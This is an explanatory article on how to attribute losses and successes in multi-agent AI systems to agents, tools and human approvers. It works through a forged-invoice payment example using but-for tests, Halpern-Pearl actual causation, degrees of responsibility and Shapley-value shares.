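# Attributing outcomes to components of distributed AI systems, and handling the uncertainty that remains

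## What does it mean to attribute an outcome to a component?

Attributing an outcome to a component of a system means claiming that the component caused the outcome or contributed a given amount to it. A component is any part to which someone might attribute the outcome: a model, an agent, a tool, a data source or a person. When one person uses one program, reading the logs is usually enough to find the cause. Attribution gets harder when several AI models work together, operate other software, exchange messages and sometimes wait for a person's approval. If such a system loses or saves a company money, several components will usually have contributed, and people who read the same record can disagree about which ones mattered.

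### Agents, tools and the trace

An agent is an AI model that takes actions in steps. The model is usually a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, which only produces text on its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes the result and repeats. The agent acts through tools, which are ordinary software such as an email search or a payment interface. Code around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. This code can also include an approval checkpoint, where the agent stops until a person agrees.

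A multi-agent system contains at least two agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They may do this through messages, structured requests or edits to a shared file. Coding tools already work like this, with one agent handing sub-tasks to several workers. Judging by the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026, firms rarely connect agents deliberately outside coding. Most customer-facing systems with several agents pass work from one agent to the next, with only one active at a time. A typical job is turning submitted documents into structured data.

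As the system runs, its software can keep a trace, a record of which component acted at each step and its input and output. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, each step also has identifiers for the step and the agent. A trace shows the order of events but not which of them mattered, and even the order can be misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when workers run in parallel, sorting the transcript by completion time can make the worker whose result arrived last look responsible for a conflict it did not cause.

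### A payment to a forged account

Suppose a company uses agents to pay its suppliers. A fraudster sends it forged documents that give a new bank account for one supplier. Agent A handles the supplier's emails and agent B handles its invoices, and both see the forged details. Neither agent has access to the other's work, and each enters the new account in the payment tool. The tool prepares a payment to that account as soon as either agent enters it. A human, H, looks at the payment and approves it, and the money goes to the fraudster.

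Either agent's entry of the forged details was enough, but no payment could be sent without H's approval. So the payment goes wrong if (A or B) and H, where A and B stand for each agent passing on those details and H stands for the approval.

| Who passes on the forged details | H approves | H refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | No loss | No loss |
| A only | Money lost | No loss |
| B only | Money lost | No loss |
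| Both A and B (what happened) | Money lost | No loss |

Suppose also that the trace is complete and everyone accepts this table. Even with no dispute about the facts, it is unclear what "attribute the loss" should mean, because the phrase covers four different questions.

### Four questions about one loss

**Who performed the action?** A and B entered the account, H approved, and the payment tool sent the money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses "attribution" this way, to mean linking an action to a particular running copy of an agent, a user or some other actor. It adds "identity binding", which means authenticating a legal identity, such as a person's or a company's, and tying the agent to it. Whether anyone can answer the question depends on how the company set up its logs. If A and B were copies of the same model running under one shared account, the log could show two entries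 under the same name, and nobody could tell which agent made which.

**What caused the outcome?** The payment tool performed the transfer, but most investigators would look for other causes too. One test is to ask of each component whether the loss would have happened without what it did. Without H's approval, the money would have stayed. But either A's or B's entry would have produced the loss without the other. By that test, H is the only cause of the three, which seems wrong because H saw details that the two agents had supplied. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, prefer a test that also counts A and B. They ask only whether something was *a* cause, so they don't have to decide which cause was the most important.

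**How much did each component contribute?** The same argument recurs when someone wants to put numbers on the contributions. One could assign a third to each, or assign half to H, who was indispensable, and split the rest between A and B. Nothing in the table favours either division, so any division needs a further principle.

**Who should answer for it?** Neither agent can answer for the loss. Porter and colleagues start from the position that AI systems cannot be legally or morally responsible, because no legal system treats them as persons and, on the paper's account, they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. A and B may have caused the loss, but the only candidates for responsibility are H, the company, and perhaps the firm that supplied the agents.

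Causing the harm does not settle the matter for these either. Negligence, the main route to a civil claim in common-law countries, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that is of a kind the duty covers. H certainly approved the payment, but whether H did anything wrong depends on what H could have checked. If H had three hundred payments to clear that afternoon, on a screen that showed only the supplier's name and the amount, much of the fault may lie with whoever designed the job. Porter and colleagues hold that a role is fair only if its holder can practically carry it out, and they warn that the nearest human operator often takes the blame regardless.

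An investigation can answer one of these questions without answering another. Reid and colleagues separate causal attribution (which agent caused the outcome) from principal attribution (on whose authority the agent acted). The company might establish that A entered the forged account but not which department had set the task, because A was working for several and there was no record of which one had set it.

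They also list three ways in which the causal part can fail. The record may be incomplete. It may be complete, but the decisive step may still be hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable, which they call diffuse causation. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) gives an example of diffuse causation in Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms began reacting to one another and prices rose without any explicit coordination. Reid and colleagues hold that better record-keeping can help with the first two failures but not with diffuse causation. This seems too optimistic, because the record of the forged payment is assumed to be perfect, and more logging would not help anyone choose between A and B.

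### What the attribution is for

People want attributions for at least four reasons: to repair the system, to train its models, to report an incident, and to decide who pays. An attribution can go wrong by naming a component that did not contribute (a wrong inclusion) or by leaving out one that did (a wrong omission). How serious each mistake is depends on the purpose.

When the goal is repair, missing a faulty component is usually worse than suspecting a healthy one. If the company's engineers fix A and overlook B, the next set of forged documents gets through B. If they suspect a healthy component, they lose some hours and perhaps make a needless change that breaks something. False suspicions matter more when there are dozens of components and each suspect takes time to examine. *VerifyMAS* (2026), which uses a language model to diagnose failed runs, sets a fairly strict standard. It instructs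 the model to name an agent only on "clear or reasonably strong evidence", and to leave out agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own action also contributed. Both A and B would meet that standard, since each passed on the forged details independently.

When attribution is used for training credit, by contrast, wrongly including a component is usually the worse error. Developers train agents by reinforcing actions that led to good results and discouraging those that led to bad ones, so the model learns from any mistaken attribution. *CARE* (2026), a method for customer-service agents that improve from their own failures, therefore puts attribution before any retraining. Where feasible, it replays the failed case while varying the model, its instructions and its tools independently. If the cause still cannot be isolated, it labels the case "multi-cause or unknown".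 Without this step, a model blamed for a broken tool might learn to work around the tool. Similarly, if A had copied the forged account from the company's own supplier database, penalising A would teach it to distrust a source that is reliable once somebody has corrected the entry. Leaving a doubtful case out of training usually means losing only one example among many.

In incident reporting, the law accepts some false alarms so that regulators hear of problems early. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of that article of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The general limit is 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. When a person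 has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within ten days. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the European Commission's draft guidance as making even an indirect link sufficient. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early and ensuring accountability among the aims. Early reporting creates some unnecessary paperwork, but a missed report can leave everyone else who uses the same system exposed.

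Providers do not have to work to this standard yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for obligations on many high-risk systems, and Pinsent Masons, another law firm, counted incident reporting among the rules that lawmakers planned to delay. An ordinary system for paying invoices would probably not count as high-risk. Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the draft guidance assumes only one system contributes to each incident, a gap that matters for multi-agent systems.

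Compensation is different again, because either mistake misallocates the same loss. Wrongly including a component makes someone pay for a loss they did not cause, while wrongly omitting one leaves the victim short or makes the other contributors cover the missing part. Which mistake is worse is a question of fairness that engineering can do little to settle.

The purposes also conflict. Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which NHS England, the body that runs England's health service, advises patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" because it is associated with blame and liability. They think this worry can be overdone, since causing a harm is only one of several conditions for being liable for it. That is logically correct, but it may not reassure a nurse who is deciding how much to tell the investigator. It may not reassure H either, whose candid account of the approval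 screen would help the engineers but might also help someone suing H.

### Credit for good outcomes

The same puzzles arise when things go well. Suppose the next forgery fails because A and B each flag the account as suspicious and H refuses the payment. Either flag alone would have been enough to warn H. The money is safe because of (A or B) and H, the same structure as before. Now the company wants to cut costs and asks which agent it could do without. Dropping either one seems harmless, because the other would have caught the forgery, but if the company drops both, H gets no warning.

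Research tends to treat failures and good outcomes separately. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, formally defines failure attribution so that it returns the empty set for any run that went normally. Researchers study good outcomes under the name "credit assignment", mostly as a problem in training. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) discusses the two together and describes several ways to give credit more finely than one score for the whole run. Developers can train a second model to reward each action, learn a separate reward for each component from outcomes estimated by re-executing everything downstream of it, or branch the run at each decision and average the results. All of these require extra models, labels or executions. A less demanding method compares the different actions that a single agent took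 from the same state on repeated attempts at a task. When no state recurs, it credits the whole run instead.

### One word, several targets

Qi and colleagues find that even within failure research, "attribution" can mean identifying the responsible agent and the critical step, the type of error, a breakdown in the interaction between agents, or a root cause in the platform that runs them. They warn that researchers can confuse the point where a failure becomes visible, its trigger, and the party that should bear responsibility. With the forged payment, the failure might become visible when the real supplier complains about an unpaid bill. The trigger came earlier, when the forged details entered the system, and the party that bears responsibility may be the company, which the trace does not show as an actor.

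Some newer work separates the targets. *ASCon* (2026) predicts the faulty agent, the erroneous step and the failure mode as separate outputs, and *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from long runs, scores the responsible role and the root step independently. But researchers who agree on the target may still define the right answer differently. *LongRCA Bench* places the root at the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which nobody later repaired, and it excludes steps that only carry an existing error forward. In the payment example, that rule selects whichever of A and B entered the forged account first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* treats an early mistake as recoverable while a later component has the explicit job of catching it, and attributes the failure to the checker who misses it, which here is H. Each rule is reasonable for some purpose, since the first finds where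 the bad data came in and the second finds which safeguard failed. Given the same trace, a method that answered "H" would be wrong on *LongRCA Bench* and right on *Seeing the Whole Elephant*.

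## When does a component count as a cause?

Both of those benchmark rules pick one cause from several, so applying them requires a way to tell which components are causes. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the problem of actual causation. It concerns a particular event, such as a single payment to a fraudster. Evidence for a general claim, such as "forged invoices cause losses", may not settle what caused a particular loss.

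### The but-for test and where it fails

Most definitions start from the but-for test: a component is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without what it did. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) notes that this is also the standard test in law. In the payment example, only H passes it. The two agents fail because either one's entry was enough without the other's.

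The test also works on groups. A and B pass it together, since no payment would have gone out if neither had entered the account. But this doesn't settle A's individual responsibility. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* that one must then either hold only the group responsible or hold all members equally responsible, whatever each one did. They find neither option satisfying.

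The test fails in cases of overdetermination and preemption. In overdetermination, two or more components each suffice for the outcome, so removing any one of them doesn't change it. In preemption, one cause acts before a backup that would have had the same effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Almost everyone says that Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her.

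The forged payment could be either, because the table of outcomes does not give the order of events. If the two entries reached the payment tool together, the loss is overdetermined. If A's entry came first and the tool prepared the payment from it, B was only a backup. A record of messages may not show the difference. In *Audita*, a system for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, Du and Chen (2026) built pairs of simulated accidents with identical message records. Both commands took effect in one accident of each pair, while in the other a lock stopped the second command before it reached the machinery. Any method that reads only the messages must give both accidents the same verdict, so it gets one wrong.

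### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl made the most influential attempt to repair the but-for test. It starts with a structural causal model, which is a list of variables and, for each variable the model explains, an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. Background conditions, which the model takes as given, set the values of the remaining variables.

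For the payment, let A and B each equal 1 if the agent of that name enters the forged account, and let H equal 1 if H approves whatever payment appears. The loss is then L = (A or B) and H. The background conditions include the arrival of the forged documents, and in the actual case all four variables equal 1. To find what would have happened otherwise, the analyst sets one variable to a new value, leaves the other equations unchanged and recalculates.

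An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. The analyst can hold some other variables at chosen values so that, with those held, changing the event removes the outcome.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. (Otherwise "H approved and sneezed" would count as a cause.)

The three published versions differ in their second condition, over which values the analyst may choose. The 2001 version allows values that never occurred, so the analyst can suppose that B had not entered the account. The loss then depends on A, so A is a cause, and by the same reasoning B is too. To avoid making everything a cause, this version also requires that the outcome return when the event is put back, even if other variables on the path between them are reset to their actual values.

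The check turned out to be too weak. If one person loads a gun that nobody fires and somebody else shoots the prisoner, the 2001 version counts the loading as a cause of death, because the analyst may suppose that the loaded gun was fired and the other was not. A 2005 revision blocks this by requiring the outcome to return even when only some of the supposed changes are in place. Both versions still give odd results. In a 17–2 election, neither counts the two people who backed the loser as causes of the winner's victory, but both do if there is a third candidate who gets no votes.

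Halpern's 2015 version is stricter and simpler. The analyst may hold variables fixed only at their actual values. This version handles the bottle example if the model has separate variables for each rock hitting. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because holding actual facts fixed never makes the bottle's breaking depend on it.

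In the payment example, B did enter the account, so under the 2015 version the analyst cannot suppose otherwise while testing A. A is therefore not a cause by itself but part of a joint cause with B. This result is more useful to an engineer than the older one, under which A and B each count as a cause whether either entry was enough or the fraud needed both. From a joint cause of this kind, the engineer can tell that fixing one agent would not have saved the money. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and settles for showing that his is useful.

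### Degrees of responsibility

All three versions give a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k+1) for a cause and 0 for anything else. Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has a degree of 1.

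For the forged payment, B has to change before a change to A would affect the outcome, so k = 1 and A's degree is 1/2. B's degree is also 1/2. H's approval was decisive without any other change, so k = 0 and H's degree is 1.

| Test | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| 2001 and 2005 definitions | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| 2015 definition | Part of a joint cause | Part of a joint cause | Cause |
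| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The degrees add up to 2, and they need not add up to 1. They measure how close each component was to being decisive, so they are not shares of the cost. If ten agents had each entered the forged account, each would have a degree of 1/10 and H would still have a degree of 1.

The same calculation applies to good outcomes. When A and B each flagged a forgery and H refused the payment, the degrees for A, B and H were again 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest using such numbers to measure how well a system tolerates faults. A's low degree shows that the system had a backup for A, not that A was useless. H's degree of 1 shows that H was a single point of failure.

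Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, defining the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given the person's beliefs before acting. If H thought that one payment in a thousand was forged, H's degree of blame for approving this one is 0.001, even though H's degree of responsibility is 1. A lawyer for the company might reply that H should have known better, perhaps because the new account number came with an obvious warning sign. The formula works with either the beliefs H had or the beliefs H should have had, so the two sides would then have to argue about which to use.

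### When agents react to one another

A and B worked separately, but in many systems one agent's action changes what the next one sees. Qi and colleagues report that much of an action's effect can travel through the other agents' later responses. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) extended the theory to such cases in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. The process in their title is a standard mathematical model of several agents acting over time, in which each agent sees only part of the situation and chance affects what happens next. Triantafyllou and colleagues rewrote it as a structural causal model and tried the existing definitions on it.

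The but-for test goes wrong when an agent has a backup plan. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always takes the second unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin uses the first chance and the victim dies. Undoing only the first poisoning would not save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. The but-for cause is therefore a pair, poisoning the water the first time and refraining the second time, but it is strange to count refraining from poisoning someone among the causes of their death.

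Halpern's 2015 definition avoids this result but fails in other cases. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine instead. The definition allows us to hold the poisoned wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine. The victim then lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Under the same definition, an agent would be at fault for checking the wrong invoices if a fraudster learned which ones it checks and forged the others.

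Triantafyllou and colleagues add two requirements. First, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing in the imagined run. Second, no smaller combination of causes and supposed changes can be enough to alter the outcome. Under both requirements, the bodyguard is no longer part of the cause, and the assassin's first poisoning is a cause by itself.

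They measured how often this matters in a card game between two teams of two. For each of five hand sizes, they used 50 games that the studied team lost or drew. With six cards each, the team's two players made twelve choices per game. In at least half of those games, the 2015 definition wrongly listed two or more choices as parts of causes, and the but-for test wrongly listed three or more. Correcting the errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the scoring method. Those figures come from the worst games, so they show how large the error can get but are a poor guide to a typical game. A single game can also have many causes. In one five-card game, in which every player matched every prize card and nobody scored, 19 separate combinations of causes and conditions would have turned the draw into a win.

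Their work also shows that the 1/(k+1) formula creates a bad incentive, because it can assign less responsibility to a more persistent agent. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of 1, while one who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because an investigator must undo two acts. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a family of scores that leave an agent's own backup actions out of the count, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

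### Search, missing facts and chance

Finding causes this way takes a lot of computation. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under his 2015 definition is NP-complete, so with every known method the search can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The older versions of the definition are harder in general. In a test by Urbaniak and colleagues with a one-hour limit on inexpensive hardware, exact search failed at 17 variables, and many agent runs have more steps than that.

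Approximation can greatly reduce the computation needed to attribute responsibility. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a search method that concentrates on promising combinations of changes. Exhaustive search of a single ten-card game could take more than ten billion simulated steps, but this method found the exact degrees of responsibility within about 420,000. To keep the search manageable, Triantafyllou and Radanovic considered only combinations of at most four changes.

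Those results assume that the investigator knows the background conditions, including every random draw, which is rarely true with real agents. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and the trace shows what B wrote but not what it would have written if A's message had been different. Triantafyllou and Radanovic handle this by drawing ten sets of background conditions that fit the trace, calculating the degrees of responsibility under each, and averaging them. In more than 75% of runs, the result was within 0.25 of the true degree for every player. That is a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 1, and more computing did not always eliminate the error. If many different background conditions fit the trace, even an unlimited search cannot recover the exact answer.

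*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) builds probability into the responsibility score itself. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both had braked, so only 0.88 of the risk was avoidable. Mu and Najib divide that amount using the Shapley value, an averaging rule that the next section explains. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was more likely to stop if it braked.

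These scores describe the cars' strategies, so they are the same for every crash those strategies produce. If the road was too icy that day for braking to prevent the crash, the first car's decision not to brake made no difference, but its score is still 0.64.

Urbaniak and colleagues focus more on the individual case. They imagine a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all others. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her as a woman, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But Alice never actually failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is the cause.

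Halpern's definition requires that holding some set of facts fixed reveals such a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample many sets and average the results, which gives a graded score and works when the bank's rules apply only some of the time. Under the same one-hour limit, their method handled roughly 73 to 145 variables, and it identified the right cause 85% of the time in models of up to 89 variables. Sampling can miss a dependence that only a rare set of facts reveals. The method also requires an existing causal model, and the analyst must choose how to weight the sets, which alternative values to try and how to score the change.

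### Does the modeller decide the verdict?

Those choices invite the objection that the result merely reflects the analyst's assumptions. The payment example shows how serious this objection is. If A's entry came first, an analyst could add two variables to the model, one for whether the tool prepared a payment from A's entry and one for whether it prepared a payment from B's. The tool acted on A's entry and did nothing with B's. If the analyst holds that inaction fixed and removes A's entry, no money leaves the company. A is now a cause by itself, and B is not a cause. The scores for A, B and H change from 1/2, 1/2 and 1 to 1, 0 and 1, although every row of the original table stays the same. Chockler and Halpern report the same change for Suzy, from 1/2 to 1. They add that her degree returns to 1/2 if the analyst rules out the scenario in which Billy throws accurately and still misses.

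An analysis can identify something as a cause only if its model includes it. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a study of losses made by financial agents, found that three earlier methods for tracing agent failures vary only the agents' own steps, so they can never identify a broken price feed as the cause. Du and Chen instead included a separate variable for each required action that nobody took. In their tests, several agents solved mathematics problems and another, the aggregator, had a stated duty to combine the answers correctly. In 138 of 145 failures, the causes identified included both the agent that made the mistake and the aggregator that should have prevented its effect.

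The analyst also has to choose what counts as normal. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that equations alone cannot capture people's judgements about causes. A later extension lets the analyst rank situations by how normal they are and ignore any imagined situation less normal than what really happened. This removes some silly verdicts, such as crediting a bodyguard's antidote with saving someone whom nobody had poisoned. But it also lets the analyst's definition of "normal" determine which components count as causes. If "normal" means what usually happens, and agents usually enter the details they receive and H usually approves, then every situation in which they act differently is less normal, and none of the three is a cause. If it means what the company's rules require, and the rules say to confirm a new bank account by telephone, all three still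 count as causes.

Researchers also disagree about how to define a cause. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes two decades of proposed definitions, counterexamples and new proposals, and notes that some authors now prefer having several definitions to searching for one. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) accommodates this disagreement by making the test for causation an input to its search algorithms, so a user can substitute a different test.

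Halpern replies that a verdict ought to depend on the model. By including or omitting a variable for how the payment came about, the modeller decides whether the mechanism matters or only the result. Writing the model down also lets other people challenge it, for example by checking the tool's log, which may show whether A's entry came first. A person or language model that reads a trace and names a culprit makes the same choices without recording them. An unrecorded choice can change the verdict. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always state the standard it uses.

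This reply is a persuasive argument for stating the model, but it does not produce a single answer. The firm that supplied A will prefer the simple model and the firm that supplied B the detailed one, and each can defend its choice openly. Evidence also cannot settle some choices. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that different models can match all the probabilities of a multi-agent process and still give different results for what would have happened in one particular run. The case for calling H a cause is stronger, because Halpern proved that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions, and H passes it in both models of the payment. To exclude H as a cause, one has to argue that approving the payment was the normal thing to do.

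## Can an outcome be divided into shares?

People who agree that A, B and H all caused the loss may still disagree about how much of it to attribute to each. Degrees of responsibility don't settle this, because they need not add up to a whole. If the fraudster took $60,000, the shares must add up to $60,000.

### Leave-one-out credit

The obvious measure to try is leave-one-out credit, which expresses the but-for test as a number: the outcome with a component minus the outcome without it. ("Credit" covers blame as well as praise.) If the loss counts as 1 and no loss as 0, H, who passes the but-for test, gets a credit of 1 − 0 = 1. A and B, which fail it, get 1 − 1 = 0 each, so H owes the whole $60,000.

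These credits add up to 1 only by coincidence. If A alone had received the forged documents, the loss would have required both A's entry and H's approval. Each would then have a credit of 1, for a total of 2. Duplicated work lowers the total instead. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three agents all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent leaves the score at 14, so all three get zero credit.

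An engineer who trusted those zeros would leave A and B unrepaired. *MeClear* (2026), a method for removing harmful entries from an agent's memory, deals with a similar problem, in which two entries carry the same bad evidence. Deleting only one leaves performance as poor as before, so a leave-one-out search would keep both.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, proposed a way round this in 1953. Imagine the components joining one at a time in a random order. Each receives whatever change in the outcome its arrival brings about, and its Shapley value is the average of those changes over every possible order. Three components can join in six orders:

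| Order of joining | Whose arrival completes the loss |
|---|---|
| A, B, H | H |
| A, H, B | H |
| B, A, H | H |
| B, H, A | H |
| H, A, B | A |
| H, B, A | B |

H completes the loss in four of the six orders, and A and B each complete it in one. The shares are therefore 1/6 ($10,000) for A, 1/6 ($10,000) for B and 2/3 ($40,000) for H.

The general formula for the share of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

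where n is the number of components and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the outcome when only the members of S take part, so the second bracket is what i adds to S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, the only subset that matters is the one containing H alone, and its weight is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6. The figures for the two cars at the snowy junction come from the same averaging. The first car's braking would avoid 0.8 of the risk if it braked alone and a further 0.48 if the second car was already braking, and the average is 0.64.

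Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole outcome.
- **Symmetry:** components that add the same amount to every subset get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a component that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the outcome is the sum of two parts, such as two separate losses, each component's share is the sum of its shares in the parts.

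*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument that Shapley credit is fair on conditions like these. But the theorem takes the list of components and the value of every subset as given, and does not establish that either is right. It also does not prove that anyone must accept the four conditions. The Banzhaf index, a rule from the study of voting power, drops the efficiency condition and weights all subsets equally. It assigns 1/4 to A, 1/4 to B and 3/4 to H, which add up to 5/4.

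Shapley values also assume that components share a joint effect equally. The loss can be written as AH + BH − ABH, where each letter is 1 if that component took part and 0 if it did not. The last term corrects for counting the loss twice when A and B both act. Jiang and colleagues compute Shapley values from this form by splitting each term equally among its members. A gets half of the first term and loses a third of the last, so its share is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Equal splitting follows from symmetry, since neither A nor H can produce their joint effect alone. Someone might still think that H should count double, because checking payments was H's job. A weighted version of the rule allows this and gives A, B and H shares of 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6.

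### Redrawing the components

Suppose A and B are copies of the same model and the company's lawyer lists them as a single component, "the agents". The agents and H can join in only two orders, and each completes the loss in one of them, so each now has a share of 1/2. H's bill falls from $40,000 to $30,000, although every message, entry and approval is the same.

H's bill changes again if the list grows. A thorough investigator might add the payment tool, because no money could have left without it. The tool and H then get 5/12 each and the two agents 1/12 each, which lowers H's bill to $25,000.

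A supplier could exploit this by adding redundant agents. If a firm supplied one agent that entered the forged account, that agent's share would be 1/2. If it supplied ten such agents, each able to cause the loss with H's approval, their combined share would be 1/11 and H's would be 10/11. Shapley credit treats an original agent and its duplicate alike. When B joins A and H, A's share drops from 1/2 to 1/6, B also gets 1/6, and H's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Yang, Mallick and colleagues suggest that an agent which duplicates another's work earns almost no Shapley credit, but that is true of leave-one-out credit instead.

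Some versions of the Shapley value take account of groups. The Owen value first divides the outcome between groups and then divides each group's share among its members. If A and B form one group, they get 1/4 each and H gets 1/2, so H's share is the same whether the two agents appear separately or together. But somebody has to decide that A and B belong in a group, and the firm that supplied H's approval screen has a stake in that decision.

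### What stands in for a missing component

Every v(S) in the formula describes a situation in which some components are missing, so the analyst must decide what happens in their absence. In the payment example, removing H has so far meant that nobody approves the payment and no money leaves. Suppose instead that the company releases payments automatically when no approver is available. Removing H then changes nothing, so H's share is zero and A and B split the loss equally.

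| How the analyst divides the loss | A and B together | H | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out credit | 0 | 1 | Not listed |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 2/3 | Not listed |
| Shapley value, A and B merged | 1/2 | 1/2 | Not listed |
| Shapley value, payment tool included | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Shapley value, automatic approval if H is absent | 1 | 0 | Not listed |

Researchers choose different baselines for measuring a component's contribution. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the contributions of an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. They ran each module on either the model under test or a weaker one, Llama3-8B, rather than removing it, and tested all 16 combinations. They chose Llama3-8B partly because it is open and easy to run. A module's share therefore measures its improvement over Llama3-8B, and a different weak model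 could have produced different shares.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, tried several stand-ins on the same systems. In PlanCraft, a test where agents plan in the video game Minecraft, one setup had a single agent coordinating the others. Removing agents outright from this setup concentrated the shares on a few of them, because little works without a coordinator. Giving agents a different underlying model spread the shares much more evenly. On a scale where 1 means perfectly equal shares, removal scored 0.58 and replacement 0.93. They conclude that importance is not a single fixed quantity.

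Removal also creates subsets that cannot run. A common solution is to score them zero, but Lu and colleagues point out that this may confuse doing the task well with keeping the system running. Another approach, which takes less computation, is to have a language model read the task and guess how the team would have done without a given agent. On PlanCraft, these guesses disagreed with real runs in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the team failed. A stronger model did not guess better. Removal can mislead even when the system still runs. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that deleting an agent's message changes what later agents read, and that the resulting bias does not shrink with more runs.

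The shares also depend on how the analyst scores the outcome. Lu and colleagues tested a team of medical agents on diagnosis and on ethical reasoning, replacing one agent's model at a time. The ranking of the agents almost reversed between the two tests. Replacing the models behind three agents, including the specialist, raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without hurting diagnosis. Removing three agents instead of replacing their models lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

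### The cost of trying every subset

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the system with every subset of its components, and n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Three components have eight subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Because language models behave partly at random, one run per subset is seldom enough. Lu and colleagues used 100 tasks and ran each configuration three times. At that rate, computing exact Shapley values for five agents takes 9,600 runs, while leave-one-out takes 1,800.

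The usual shortcut is to sample random orders and average what each component adds. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. If A's true share is 0.17, an estimate from 100 random orders will usually fall between about 0.09 and 0.24. That range accounts only for the random choice of orders and assumes that the value of each subset is known exactly, which is optimistic when another language model does the scoring. Jiang and colleagues had a model grade medical answers three times under settings meant to remove randomness. On 22% of the grading criteria, the three verdicts disagreed for at least one subset of agents.

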